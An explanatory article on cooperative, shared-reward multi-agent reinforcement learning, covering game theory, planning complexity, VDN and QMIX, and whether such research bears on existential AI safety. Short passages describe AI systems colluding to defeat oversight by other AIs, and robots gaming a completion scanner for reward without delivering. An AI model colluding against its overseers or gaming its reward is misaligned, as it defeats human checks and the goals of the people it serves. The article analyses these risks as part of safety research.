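# Multi-agent reinforcement learning with a shared payoff, and how far it bears on existential safety

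## Teams with one reward, and the argument about their relevance

Multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) is a branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial, error and reward in a shared environment. An agent is any program that observes its surroundings and chooses actions, such as the controller of a warehouse robot, a player in a video game or a language model working through a list of tasks. In common-payoff MARL, often called cooperative or team MARL, all the agents receive the same reward. Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning*, consider this arguably the most studied part of the field because of its relevance to single-agent tasks.

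People disagree about whether research on agents with a shared reward helps prevent an AI catastrophe. Critics see it mostly as a way to make AI more capable, and object that it leaves out the conflicting interests behind the most serious dangers.

### Learning from reward, alone and in company

In reinforcement learning, an agent repeatedly observes the state of its environment and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a number, the reward. A policy is the rule by which the agent picks actions, and training searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Q-learning, a widespread method, estimates the total Q(s, a) that follows from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each step, it moves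 this estimate a little towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′), the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. For a single agent that sees the whole state and explores enough, these estimates converge (Amato, 2024, *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*). The agent then only has to choose the action with the highest value.

Learning is harder when several agents learn at once. Each agent's environment includes the other agents, so it changes as they learn. Researchers call this non-stationarity. An action that worked because a partner reliably stepped aside may cause a collision once the partner behaves differently. Scale is also a problem, because the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. Three robots with six possible moves each have 6³ = 216 joint moves, and ten such robots have about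 60 million.

A shared reward makes it hard to work out which agent's actions earned it, a problem called credit assignment. Suppose one robot delivers a crate while another blocks an aisle, and both receive +1. The reward doesn't distinguish the useful action from the unhelpful one, so training may reinforce both. Du and colleagues describe the "lazy agent problem", in which some agents end up doing very little while their teammates earn the reward. Individual rewards are easier to learn from, but they can give agents differing interests.

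The standard formal model of a team is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. It consists of a set of agents, a set of states, a set of actions and a set of observations for each agent, the probabilities that link joint actions to new states and observations, a time limit or discount factor, and a single reward function R(s, **a**), where **a** is the team's joint action. At each step, every agent chooses an action based only on its own past observations and actions, and the team receives a single reward. In Amato's account, the problem is cooperative because the agents share a reward, and its execution is decentralised because each agent acts on its own local view.

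Designers choose how much information the agents pool. At one extreme, a central controller directs all the agents during both training and execution, which requires fast, reliable communication. At the other, each agent learns and acts independently. Centralised training with decentralised execution (CTDE) lies in between. Training uses information about all the agents, often in a simulator, and the trained agents then act on their own observations. CTDE methods are the most common, and QMIX is a well-known example.

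### Three kinds of game

Game theorists use "game" for any situation in which each participant's result depends on what the others do. They sort games by how the participants' rewards relate to one another.

In a common-payoff game, all N agents receive the same reward, R₁ = R₂ = … = R_N. Robots that fetch goods in a warehouse play such a game if each of them receives a point whenever any of them completes an order. This condition is stricter than wanting the same thing. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes identical goals from symmetric ones. Two agents have symmetric goals if both want a prize that only one can win, and identical goals if they win or lose the prize together. Whether the warehouse robots are a team in this sense depends on their rewards, not on the setting. If each robot earned points only for its own deliveries, it could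 gain by grabbing the easy orders or refusing to give way, and the robots would no longer be a team.

In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss, so the two players have nothing to gain by cooperating. Chess is the usual example, with +1 for the winner, −1 for the loser and 0 each for a draw.

Between these extremes lie mixed-motive games, in which interests partly overlap and partly conflict. People who fish the same lake all want the stock to survive, and each would also like a bigger catch. Some invented numbers for two fishers show the difficulty (the first number in each cell is the first fisher's catch):

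| | Second fisher holds back | Second fisher overfishes |
|---|---|---|
| First fisher holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| First fisher overfishes | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

The first fisher catches more by overfishing whatever the second does, getting 4 instead of 3 if the second holds back and 2 instead of 1 if the second overfishes. The same is true for the second fisher. Both therefore overfish and catch 2 each, although they would have caught 3 each if both had held back. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy. A social dilemma is a mixed-motive game like this one, in which each agent gains by acting selfishly but all would be better off if none did.

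Small changes in reward can turn one kind of game into another. Du and colleagues give the example of a football team whose players care only about winning and pass the ball whenever that makes a goal more likely. If each player earns a bonus for every goal they score, the game becomes mixed-motive, since a player may now prefer to shoot. If the opposing manager offers a much larger sum to the first player to score an own goal, the game becomes a social dilemma.

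People rarely have exactly the same goals, and Hammond and colleagues describe virtually all real-world strategic interactions of interest as mixed-motive. A developer, however, can give many AI agents exactly the same objective. This is most likely when a single principal, meaning the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts, sets several agents to work on one task. The principal may do so because parts of the task must happen in different places at once, because one agent could not handle the whole task, or because another agent might fail. The Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on cooperation problems involving AI, says in *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* (June 2026) that most current multi-agent deployments are of this kind. It also sees the beginnings of something more complicated, in which agents from different principals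 meet on shared digital infrastructure.

### What counts as existential safety

Existential safety means preventing AI from causing human extinction or comparably severe harm. This definition follows Andrew Critch, a researcher who in 2020 rated ten areas of AI research by their likely value for existential safety. AI safety in general is much broader and includes problems such as a self-driving car braking too late. Alignment, as Critch uses the term, is narrower and means getting an AI system to do what a particular person or institution wants. Aligned systems could still contribute to a catastrophe, for example in a war between two armies whose weapons obey their commanders perfectly.

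Capability work makes AI systems better at what their developers or users want done, and safety work makes harm from them less likely. Many results do some of both, so asking what would change if the work succeeded is more useful than relying on a paper's label. A better algorithm for warehouse teams would get orders out faster and lead companies to deploy such teams sooner. A reliable way to detect that two AI systems are covering for each other would let people catch a kind of failure they now miss.

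Critch applies a test of this sort, asking what services an area of research is likely to lead to and whether they would help, without assuming that only safety-minded people will use the results. Critch expects research on making AI systems robust in unfamiliar conditions mostly to speed up the release of products, even though it sounds like safety work. Critch scores educational value separately, since a field that does little good directly may still teach researchers a great deal about how multi-agent systems go wrong.

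### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues classify the failures of groups of AI agents by whether the agents share a goal and whether people want them to cooperate.

Miscoordination is failure to work together despite having the same goal. Driving on the left and driving on the right are both good conventions and both equilibria, but drivers who follow different ones will crash even if they all want only to arrive safely. Agents can settle on a convention by training together, but not when they meet for the first time. The task of working well with a partner one has never trained with is called zero-shot coordination. Since the members of a team agree on what the best result would be, one can measure miscoordination by how far they fall short of it.

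Conflict is a failure to work together because goals differ. Hammond and colleagues use the word broadly, for any outcome of a mixed-motive game that could have been better for someone without being worse for anyone else. Overfishing a lake until it is empty is a conflict in this sense, and so are most lawsuits and wars. They cite a 2024 benchmark, GovSim, in which 15 language models managed shared resources, including a fishing lake. Even the most advanced models kept the resource from collapse in only 54% of runs.

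Collusion is unwanted cooperation. The classic example is firms that together keep prices high at their customers' expense. In AI safety, the worry extends to using one AI system to check or argue against another, because this works only if the two do not collude. Colluding agents may have had compatible goals from the start, rather than being rivals who overcame a temptation to compete. In that case, the problem is that their goals, taken together, conflict with what people want.

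Hammond and colleagues also describe seven risk factors that the classification does not cover. These factors, which include private information and poor security, can lead to harm largely regardless of the agents' incentives.

### The argument in four claims

Critch and the Cooperative AI Foundation have put forward parts of the argument that common-payoff research has little bearing on existential safety. The argument rests on four claims.

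1. A shared payoff removes conflict of interest by assumption. If each fisher in the table received the sum of both catches, they would get 6 apiece by holding back together, 5 if one of them overfished and 4 if both did. Neither would have any reason to overfish. Agents that train under such a reward never meet a partner who stands to gain by cheating them, and Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, accordingly locate the problems of trust, deception and commitment in mixed-motive games.

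2. The difficulties that remain shrink as general ability grows. Teammates mainly need to exchange information and to predict one another, and more capable agents do both better. Where they can talk, one agent can announce its plan and the rest can follow, since none of them has a motive to lie or to deviate. Hammond and colleagues find it reasonable to expect that general progress will tend to resolve miscoordination, although they allow for risks in the near term, especially where decisions take a split second or communication costs too much.

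3. Companies have commercial reasons to solve these difficulties anyway. A firm whose robots obstruct each other bears the loss itself. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Mixed Motive Settings*, a unit of its introductory course, presents the challenges of fully cooperative AI as the ones more likely to attract commercial effort. The same reasoning affects where charitable money goes: under the guidelines in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Research Grants 2025* (2025), the funder is unlikely to support research aimed at commercially valuable results, which can typically find money elsewhere.

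4. The gravest multi-agent dangers come from agents whose interests differ. AI systems that advise rival armed forces, or that make threats on their principals' behalf, may each serve their own side faithfully and still bring about a disaster that no side wanted. The Cooperative AI Foundation holds that the most important cooperation failures occur between agents with different objectives, and for that reason is much less inclined to rate fully cooperative projects highly on impact. Greater ability may not help here either. Hammond and colleagues warn that conflict and collusion, unlike miscoordination, may get worse as AI systems improve.

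Claims 1 and 4 concern what the research studies. If they hold, common-payoff work leaves out the situations in which the worst harm would arise. Claims 2 and 3 concern what would happen without the research. If they are right, the problems of teams will be solved whether or not anyone works on them for safety, and a new algorithm mainly lets companies deploy larger fleets of agents sooner. The four claims also call for different evidence. Mathematics can do much to settle claim 1, and experiments with successive generations of models bear on claim 2. Claim 3 depends on how firms use their money and staff. Claim 4 compares dangers that for the most part have not yet materialised, so assessing it relies more on expert judgement.

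There are two replies to the argument. First, a person and a machine can be modelled as a team with one payoff, since successful alignment leaves the pair with purely common interests, as Dafoe and colleagues observe. Second, skill at working together can itself make agents dangerous. Critch warns that fleets of machines might use it to cooperate with each other and leave people out.

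## What theory says a shared payoff removes and what it leaves

The first two claims are partly mathematical. Claim 1, that a shared payoff removes conflict of interest by assumption, follows almost directly from the definition of a common-payoff game. Claim 2, that the remaining difficulties shrink as agents become more capable, is harder to assess because some of those difficulties come from the agents' situation rather than a lack of skill.

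### The best joint plan is an equilibrium

Let V(s) be the payoff that every agent expects when the team follows the joint plan s, and let s* be a plan that maximizes V. If one agent could gain by changing only its own part of s*, the resulting joint plan would have a higher V, because all the agents share the same payoff. No plan has a higher V than s*, so no agent can gain by changing its part alone, and s* is a Nash equilibrium. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022), in *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria*, credit this observation to the economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner, who made it in 1972.

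Even with a shared payoff, an equilibrium may not be the best outcome for the team. Suppose two agents each get 10 if both choose A, 2 if both choose B, and nothing if they choose differently. Both choosing A is an equilibrium, but so is both choosing B, since an agent that switched alone would drop from 2 to 0. A team can therefore get stuck with the lower payoff even though every member would prefer the higher one.

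### Where the conflict goes

The prisoner's dilemma, the best-known social dilemma, has no such harmony. Each of two players can cooperate or defect. The table gives the first player's payoff, then the second's, with their sum in brackets.

| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
| First player cooperates | 3, 3 (6) | 0, 5 (5) |
| First player defects | 5, 0 (5) | 1, 1 (2) |

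As with the two fishers, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does. Giving each player the sum of both payoffs reverses this. Cooperating then earns 6 instead of 5 if the other player cooperates, and 5 instead of 2 if the other defects.

Replacing each player's payoff with the sum of both removes the conflict, but the calculation doesn't show why two players with separate interests would accept the replacement. For example, two companies might each have an AI agent and decide whether it maximises the sum or the company's own payoff. If both choose the sum, each company gets 3. If only one switches its agent to its own payoff, that company gets 5 and the other gets 0, because an agent that maximises the sum cooperates whatever the other agent does. If both switch, each gets 1. The companies are therefore in the original prisoner's dilemma, except that they are choosing objectives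 instead of actions.

This difficulty doesn't arise if one company owns both agents, because the company wants the largest total and the sum is the right reward. Emmons and colleagues ran into the limit of this approach when they chose test games from a standard collection. They left out the prisoner's dilemma because, they said, it can't be turned into a symmetric common-payoff game without destroying its essential structure.

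*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) studies the case of several principals more generally. A delegation game has one set of payoffs for the agents, which do all the acting, and another for the principals they act for. The paper proves that a game's only equilibrium can leave the principals arbitrarily far short of their best possible result, even if each agent has exactly its principal's preferences and responds perfectly to the other agents. Better control of each agent would not help, because control is already perfect.

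Principals who agree to share a reward still have to decide what goes into it. Suppose there are two possible outcomes. The first is worth 2 to the first principal and 1 to the second, and the second is worth 1 to the first principal and 2 to the second. If the shared reward puts weight w on the first principal's payoff and 1 − w on the second's, the first outcome scores 2w + (1 − w) = 1 + w and the second scores w + 2(1 − w) = 2 − w. The first outcome scores higher exactly when w is greater than one half. The first principal therefore wants w above one half and the second wants it below, so they have to bargain over the shared reward.

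The outcome that equal weights favour depends on the units of each player's payoffs, so equal weighting is not a neutral compromise. Sourbut and colleagues point out that multiplying a player's payoffs by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, leaves the player's preferences unchanged. But doubling the second player's payoffs changes the two outcomes to (2, 2) and (1, 4), and the sums, which were tied at 3, now favour the second outcome by 5 to 4.

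A weighted sum is only one way to combine players' payoffs. In the 2021 working draft *Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems*, Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues compare several formulas for two players. Their main example is a game in which two people would rather attend the same concert than different ones but disagree about which. Attending Bach together gives them payoffs of (4, 1), attending Stravinsky together gives (2, 2), and attending separate concerts gives both nothing. Maximising the sum selects Bach, by 5 to 4. Maximising the smaller payoff selects Stravinsky. Maximising the product, a rule that John Nash proposed for bargaining, selects an even mixture of the two, worth (3, 1.5), because 3 × 1.5 = 4.5 and each concert alone gives only 4. Each formula has some attractive properties, but none has all of them. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, however, they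 all select steady cooperation, so researchers who study only that game will not notice that the formulas can select different outcomes.

Claim 1 therefore holds. Training with a shared payoff starts after any bargaining over that payoff has finished, so an algorithm that does well in training has not solved any part of the bargaining problem.

### Choosing among good plans

A team whose members share a payoff may still have several optimal plans that fail when combined, such as driving on the left and driving on the right. Since both are optimal, a driver can't tell from the payoffs alone which one an oncoming driver follows.

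Still, this is a much milder problem than the one the concertgoers face. Stastny and colleagues consider a simple remedy in which each agent announces the options it would accept. The agents choose at random among the options both have named, and if there are none, each falls back on its own default. For the drivers, naming both sides of the road never does worse than naming one. The concertgoers also do reasonably well if both are flexible, averaging 3 and 1.5. But if the other stays flexible, the first can get 4 by insisting on Bach, and the second can get 2 by insisting on Stravinsky. If both insist, they go to different concerts and get nothing. Teammates therefore lose nothing by being flexible, but people with differing interests can exploit each other's flexibility.

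Identical agents can fail to coordinate even when they share a payoff. In an example from Emmons and colleagues, two self-driving taxis serve two groups of passengers, one going home and the other going to work. The team earns 2 if the taxis split up and 1 if both go to the same place. If both taxis run the same program on the same information, they make the same choice unless the program includes randomness. The best program tosses a separate fair coin in each taxi, so the taxis split up half the time and the team earns 1.5 on average.

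This coin-tossing plan is also an equilibrium. If one taxi tosses a coin, the other earns 1.5 wherever it goes. A plan is symmetric if all interchangeable agents use the same strategy, and locally optimal if no slight change, made by all of them alike, would improve it. Emmons and colleagues prove that in any common-payoff game, every locally optimal symmetric plan is a Nash equilibrium, so no single agent can improve on it by any change, large or small.

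The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that a plan is locally optimal but one agent could gain by switching to some action. Let all the interchangeable agents switch to that action with a tiny probability ε. The chance that exactly one of them switches is roughly proportional to ε, while the chance that two or more do is proportional to ε². For a small enough ε, the benefit of the single switches therefore outweighs any harm from the simultaneous ones. This slight common change improves the plan, so the plan was not locally optimal.

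Many engineers train one program for a whole team. Once training reaches such a plan, they can raise the team's reward only by changing at least two agents.

Changes by several agents at once can upset the arrangement. If one taxi starts to lean even slightly towards home, the other does strictly better by going to work, and their choices diverge. Emmons and colleagues prove that, outside certain degenerate games, a locally optimal symmetric plan is unstable in this way exactly when it involves randomising. In randomly generated games with two to five players and two to five actions, the best symmetric plans they found were unstable in 36% to 60% of games, depending on the game's size. This instability never arose in games built so that the best outcome has everyone choosing the same action. It helps the taxis, raising their payoff from 1.5 to 2, but a fleet that relies on a particular way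 of sharing out the work could lose it after small, uncoordinated updates.

More intelligence would not help the taxis break the tie, because two copies of the same program do the same thing when they receive the same inputs, however capable the program is. Serial numbers would help, since the program could send odd-numbered taxis home and even-numbered ones to work. This fix takes almost no effort once somebody has noticed the problem, which fits the claim that companies will deal with such difficulties anyway (claim 3) better than the claim that greater ability will remove them.

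### Planning with private information

The Dec-POMDP, the standard model of a team, adds time and private information to the shared payoff. Its horizon is the number of steps until the task ends. An agent's plan assigns an action to every history of observations the agent might have. Solving the model means finding the plans, one per agent, that maximize the team's expected total reward.

The number of possible plans grows very fast with the number of steps. A plan for an agent that acts three times and has two possible observations must specify an action for each of 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 histories: one before any observation, two after the first and four after the second. With two actions available each time, the agent has 2⁷ = 128 deterministic plans. Over five steps there are 31 histories and 2³¹ plans, or about 2.1 billion. Two such agents have 2⁶² joint plans.

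A large number of possible plans does not by itself make a problem hard. For three steps, a central controller that saw both agents' observations would have 4²¹ plans to choose from (over four trillion), while the pair has 128² = 16,384. But the controller can work backwards from the last step and settle each decision separately, given everything it would know by then. A team member can't do this because its best action depends on what its partner is about to do, which depends on observations that only the partner has seen. The agents therefore need whole plans that fit together.

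Complexity theory measures how much harder this makes planning. In *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2002), Bernstein, Givan and colleagues ask whether a given team has a joint plan with an expected reward of at least K. They prove that this question is NEXP-complete for two or more agents when the horizon is shorter than the number of states. NEXP contains the yes-or-no problems for which a computer could confirm a "yes" in exponential time if given a solution, and the NEXP-complete problems are the hardest of these. The same question takes only polynomial time for one agent that sees the whole state. For one agent with a partial view, it is PSPACE-complete, so a polynomial amount of memory is enough. P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time, is known to differ from NEXP, so no polynomial-time algorithm exists for the team problem. Theorists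 generally believe that NEXP is also larger than EXP, the class of problems solvable in exponential time. If so, the worst cases of the team problem take longer than exponential time.

The proof turns a known NEXP-complete puzzle into a task for two agents. The puzzle is to decide whether tiles of given types can cover an n × n grid so that neighbouring tiles always match and a particular tile sits in the corner. A grid 10²⁰ squares wide takes a few characters to describe but has 10⁴⁰ squares. In the version by Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, from an earlier conference paper of the same title, each agent sees a randomly chosen square and names a tile for it, without knowing which square the other saw. The team scores 0 if the answers are consistent (for instance, identical tiles for the same square and matching tiles for neighbouring squares) and −1 otherwise. The agents can be sure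 of scoring 0 only if both answer from the same valid tiling of the entire grid, so deciding whether a perfect plan exists means solving the puzzle.

Some team problems are easier to solve. In *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2004), Goldman and Zilberstein consider teams whose combined observations reveal the state. If each agent's movements and observations are also independent of the others', the problem drops from NEXP-complete to NP-complete. If the team also has a single goal state and every action reduces the payoff by the same amount, the problem can be solved in polynomial time. Giving a team a goal to reach without such independence leaves the problem NEXP-complete. In practice, engineers use methods such as value decomposition to search for good plans rather than provably best ones.

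### What free communication changes

Pynadath and Tambe prove in *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* (2002) that agents with a shared payoff can do no better than report everything they observe, provided that messages arrive instantly and without errors, and that sending them doesn't reduce the payoff. Full reporting does at least as well as any other scheme, including silence or lies, because an agent that knows everyone's observations can work out which messages the others would have sent under that scheme and act as it would have acted on them.

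Once every agent knows what all of them have observed, the team faces the same planning problem as a single agent that has all the sensors and chooses all the actions. For example, if the two tile-placing agents told each other their squares, they would need only two tiles that fit together, not a tiling of the whole grid. The table gives Pynadath and Tambe's results for four kinds of team.

| What the agents observe | No communication, or communication at a cost | Free communication |
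|---|---|---|
| Each agent sees the whole state | P-complete | P-complete |
| Their combined observations reveal the state | NEXP-complete | P-complete |
| Even their combined observations leave it uncertain | NEXP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| They observe nothing | NP-complete | NP-complete |

Messages that cost something bring the difficulty back, because the agents must then decide which ones are worth sending. In STEAM, an earlier teamwork program of Tambe's, an agent that learns that the team has reached its goal tells the others if τ × C_mt > C_c, where τ is the probability that some teammates haven't noticed, C_mt is the cost if they carry on needlessly, and C_c is the cost of the message. If τ is 10%, C_mt is 50 and C_c is 3, the agent sends the message, because 0.1 × 50 = 5 is more than 3. Pynadath and Tambe found that this simple rule leads to unnecessary messages in a significant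 range of settings. Calculating this one decision exactly takes time that grows exponentially with the horizon.

These results partly support claim 2. Much of the extra difficulty of planning for a team rather than a single agent comes from private information, which agents can eliminate by sharing what they know. Language models can already exchange far more information, and more flexibly, than the robots Pynadath and Tambe had in mind.

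But whether communication is free depends on the setting as well as on the agents. A more capable agent can still have a slow radio link or a jammed channel, and privacy rules may forbid it to share what it has seen. The proof also assumes that all the agents understand every message the same way. Hammond and colleagues note that agents with different interfaces to the same tools may lack this common understanding, and that agents in unfamiliar situations may not realise they need to coordinate. Even with perfect communication, the agents still face a planning problem in which the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the size of the team.

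Greater ability cannot make every team problem easy to solve optimally either, because the theorem of Bernstein and colleagues applies to every algorithm, including any that a far more intelligent system might invent. This is a weak objection to claim 2, since a theorem about the worst case does not establish how often hard cases arise in warehouses or on roads. Amato remarks that most real-world problems are intractable to solve optimally anyway, and claim 2 requires only that more able agents come close enough to the best plan on the tasks people give them. Theory does not settle whether they do, so the evidence has to come from experiments.

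### A team with the wrong goal

All these results concern how well a team can maximize a given shared reward, but the people who wrote the reward may have wanted something else. Suppose a company gives two warehouse robots a point for each order that its computer marks as complete. Working separately, the robots deliver ten orders an hour and earn 10 points. If one robot held a crate in front of the scanner while the other kept resetting the scanner, they could earn 100 points an hour and deliver nothing. Only a well-coordinated pair manages this, so better teamwork raises the reward but stops the deliveries.

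Sourbut and colleagues distinguish alignment, which is how closely an agent's preferences match its principal's, from capability, which is how well the agent pursues the preferences it has. Maximally capable agents get the best result for themselves, but this is guaranteed to be the best result for their principals only if the agents are also perfectly aligned. The model gives each agent its own principal, but the distinction applies equally to a team that works for one company.

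This is the alignment problem of a single agent. A team that communicates freely is equivalent to one decision-maker, so a wrong reward misdirects the team just as it would a single agent. Hammond and colleagues leave alignment out of their survey of multi-agent risks because it arises in much the same way with one AI system. Dafoe and colleagues similarly distinguish "vertical" coordination, between a person and the machine that serves them, from "horizontal" coordination among several principals, which they regard as central to their field.

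The warehouse example also limits claim 1, because a shared payoff removes conflict only among the agents that share it. Emmons and colleagues extend their theorem to several teams, each with its own common payoff, and find that no member of any team can gain by deviating alone, even if the teams are strongly opposed. People whose interests the reward leaves out are in a similar position to an opposing team, and better coordination among the agents leaves them worse off. One response is to include the person in the team. Assistance games do this by giving the robots the human's own payoff, which the robots may have to learn.

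## How team-learning algorithms work

A team that knows the rules of its task can calculate a plan. Learning agents don't know the rules and have only their observations and the shared reward to learn from. Amato knows of no learning method that is guaranteed to find the best joint policy for a Dec-POMDP without a model of the task, although such methods exist for single agents. The algorithms below therefore aim for good joint policies, not necessarily the best ones, and differ mainly in how much information the agents pool while they learn.

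### Learning separately or as one

In independent Q-learning, each agent runs ordinary Q-learning and treats its teammates as part of the environment. Agent i keeps estimates Qᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ), where hᵢ is its history of observations and actions. The agent updates these estimates from the shared reward.

The update has no term for the teammates, so their changing behavior (non-stationarity) can distort it. For example, a good action can look bad because a teammate was trying something random at the time. Deep learning adds another difficulty because agents usually learn from stored experience, and old entries reflect how their teammates used to behave.

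Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2020), in *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, review several remedies. One early method ignores any result that would lower an estimate of an action's value, assuming that a teammate's exploration caused the low result. It provably finds the best joint policy if the environment has no randomness and only one joint action is optimal. In a random environment, agents that ignore low results overestimate the value of their actions. Later methods therefore lower estimates slowly, or ignore low results early in training and give them more weight later.

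At the other extreme, one central learner treats the whole team as a single agent. It chooses everyone's actions, so no teammate can act unexpectedly. But five agents with ten actions each have 10⁵ = 100,000 joint actions, and ordinary Q-learning has to find the best of them at every step.

Some methods reduce the number of options to consider. The Multi-Agent Transformer picks actions one agent at a time, taking into account the choices already made, so for five agents with ten actions each, it considers 50 options instead of 100,000. Coordination graphs split the team's value into parts that each depend on a few agents. Both approaches generally need a central controller or communication while the team is working. A central policy is also hard to split up after training, since it may make one agent's action depend on what another has seen.

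### Training together, acting apart

Centralised training with decentralised execution (CTDE) is the compromise between these extremes and pools information only during training. The learning algorithm can then use every agent's observations and actions, and often the full state. Amato traces the idea to research on teams in the 1950s and 1960s, including work by Marschak and Radner. In that research, a planner solves the problem for the whole team and then gives each member their part of the solution. Amato notes that nobody seems to have defined CTDE formally.

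There are two main families of algorithms for centralized training with decentralized execution (CTDE). Value decomposition gives each agent its own value function and trains these functions by combining their outputs into one estimate for the team. Policy-gradient methods adjust the agents' policies directly, often using a central network that estimates how well the team is doing.

### Adding values together

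Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017), in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, introduced the simplest form of deep value decomposition, known as VDN. They wanted to prevent lazy agents and "spurious rewards", which an agent receives for something a teammate did. VDN estimates the team's value as a sum:

Q_tot(**h**, **a**) = Q₁(h₁, a₁) + Q₂(h₂, a₂) + … + Qₙ(hₙ, aₙ)

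Here **h** stands for all the agents' histories and **a** for their joint action.

The agents play through the task, each usually choosing the action with its highest Qᵢ and sometimes a random one. The trainer stores the results and later draws samples from them. For each sample, it adds up the agents' estimates for the actions they took to get Q_tot, and compares this with a target, y = r + γ(max Q₁ + … + max Qₙ). The maxima are taken over actions at the next step and come from an older copy of the networks, which keeps the target steady. The trainer then adjusts all the agents' networks to reduce the squared error (y − Q_tot)².

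This procedure assigns credit without information about who earned the reward. If the team does well whenever one robot carries a crate, regardless of what its teammate does, the sum fits best when that robot's network assigns a high value to carrying.

The sum of the agents' Qᵢ values is largest when each Qᵢ is largest, so each agent can choose its action separately. Five agents with ten actions each compare 50 values in total. Only the sum has to match the team's reward, so an agent's Qᵢ is not a forecast of its individual reward. For example, adding 3 to all of one agent's values and subtracting 3 from all of another's would leave the sum and every agent's choice unchanged.

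### QMIX

A sum can't represent two actions that are worth more together than apart. Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2018), in *QMIX*, replaced it with a function that the algorithm learns. QMIX has three parts:

- **Agent networks.** Each agent has a recurrent neural network, which carries a memory from step to step. It takes in the agent's latest observation and previous action and outputs a value Qᵢ for every action the agent could take next.
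- **A mixing network.** This network combines the values of the agents' chosen actions into Q_tot. Its weights, the numbers by which it multiplies its inputs, are never negative. Raising any agent's Qᵢ can therefore raise Q_tot or leave it unchanged, but cannot lower it. In symbols, ∂Q_tot/∂Qᵢ ≥ 0 for every agent i.
- **Hypernetworks.** These small networks take in the full state and produce the weights of the mixing network. Taking absolute values keeps the weights from being negative. The hypernetworks also produce the biases, constants that the mixing network adds, and these can have either sign.

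The hypernetworks let the state affect the mixture in any way. For example, a medic's choice could matter more when a teammate is wounded. If the state instead passed through the non-negative weights along with the agents' values, Q_tot could never fall as a feature of the state rose, even if that feature was the number of enemies.

For a batch of b samples, QMIX minimises the loss

L = Σ (yⱼ − Q_tot)², summed over j = 1, …, b, with yⱼ = r + γ max Q_tot,

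where the maximum is again for the next step and comes from an older copy of the networks. The error passes back through the mixing network to the agents. Each agent's correction is proportional to ∂Q_tot/∂Qᵢ, so an agent whose value hardly affected the total in that state gets a small correction. After training, the agents keep only their own networks.

The non-negative weights let each agent choose its action alone. If the agents start from any joint action and switch, one at a time, to the action with their own highest Qᵢ, Q_tot never falls, so the final joint action is at least as good as the starting one. This holds even when they start from the joint action with the highest Q_tot, so the agents' separate choices reach the joint maximum. The weights also make the maximum in the loss easy to find.

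*QTRAN* (2019) sets out the general condition, called individual-global-max (IGM):

argmax Q_tot(**h**, **a**) = (argmax Q₁(h₁, a₁), …, argmax Qₙ(hₙ, aₙ))

The Individual-Global-Max (IGM) condition holds if the joint action with the highest team value (the argmax of Q_tot) consists of each agent's own highest-valued action. Monotonic mixing guarantees IGM, but other functions can satisfy it too. IGM concerns only the learned values, so if Q_tot is wrong, the agents may satisfy IGM and still choose a poor joint action.

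### A game that addition gets wrong

Rashid and colleagues illustrate the difference between VDN and QMIX with a two-step game for two agents. In the first step, one agent picks a safe or a risky branch. In the second, each agent chooses A or B. On the safe branch, the team gets a reward of 7 whatever the agents choose. On the risky branch, it gets 8 if both choose B, 1 if only one does and 0 if neither does.

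If the data contain every joint action equally often, the best additive fit to a cell is its row average plus its column average minus the overall average. In the risky branch, the row and column averages for B are both (1 + 8)/2 = 4.5, and the overall average is 2.5. The fit for the best cell is therefore 4.5 + 4.5 − 2.5 = 6.5. The table compares the exact additive fit with the values that VDN and QMIX learned in 5,000 episodes of random play.

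| Choices in the risky branch | Payoff | Exact additive fit | VDN | QMIX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and A | 0 | −1.5 | −1.87 | 0.00 |
| A and B | 1 | 2.5 | 2.31 | 1.00 |
| B and A | 1 | 2.5 | 2.33 | 1.00 |
| B and B | 8 | 6.5 | 6.51 | 8.00 |

VDN estimates the value of the risky branch at about 6.5, so it wrongly takes the safe one and earns 7. *A Recipe for Stable Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which uses the same game, explains that the benefit of coordinating cannot be split into separate contributions from each agent.

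QMIX takes the risky branch and earns 8. A monotonic function can fit the payoffs in this branch because B is better than A whatever the other agent does. For example, if each agent values A at 0 and B at 1, and z is the sum of the two agents' values, then the function z + 6 × max(0, z − 1) never decreases as z grows, and it equals 0, 1 and 8 when z is 0, 1 and 2.

### A game that QMIX gets wrong

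In a game from *QTRAN*, two agents each have three actions, and each agent's best action depends on the other's. The table gives the team's payoff, with the best additive fit in brackets.

| | Partner plays A | Partner plays B | Partner plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent plays A | 8 (−6.22) | −12 (−4.89) | −12 (−4.89) |
| Agent plays B | −12 (−4.89) | 0 (−3.56) | 0 (−3.56) |
| Agent plays C | −12 (−4.89) | 0 (−3.56) | 0 (−3.56) |

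With a partner that chooses at random, A earns (8 − 12 − 12)/3 = −5.33 on average, while B and C each earn −4. The average of the whole table is −4.44. The additive fit is −5.33 − 5.33 + 4.44 = −6.22 for the best cell and −4 − 4 + 4.44 = −3.56 for the zero cells. Both agents therefore avoid A, and the team gets 0 instead of 8. Researchers call this relative overgeneralisation. An agent judges an action by its average payoff across its partner's choices, even though the partner could learn to choose the matching action.

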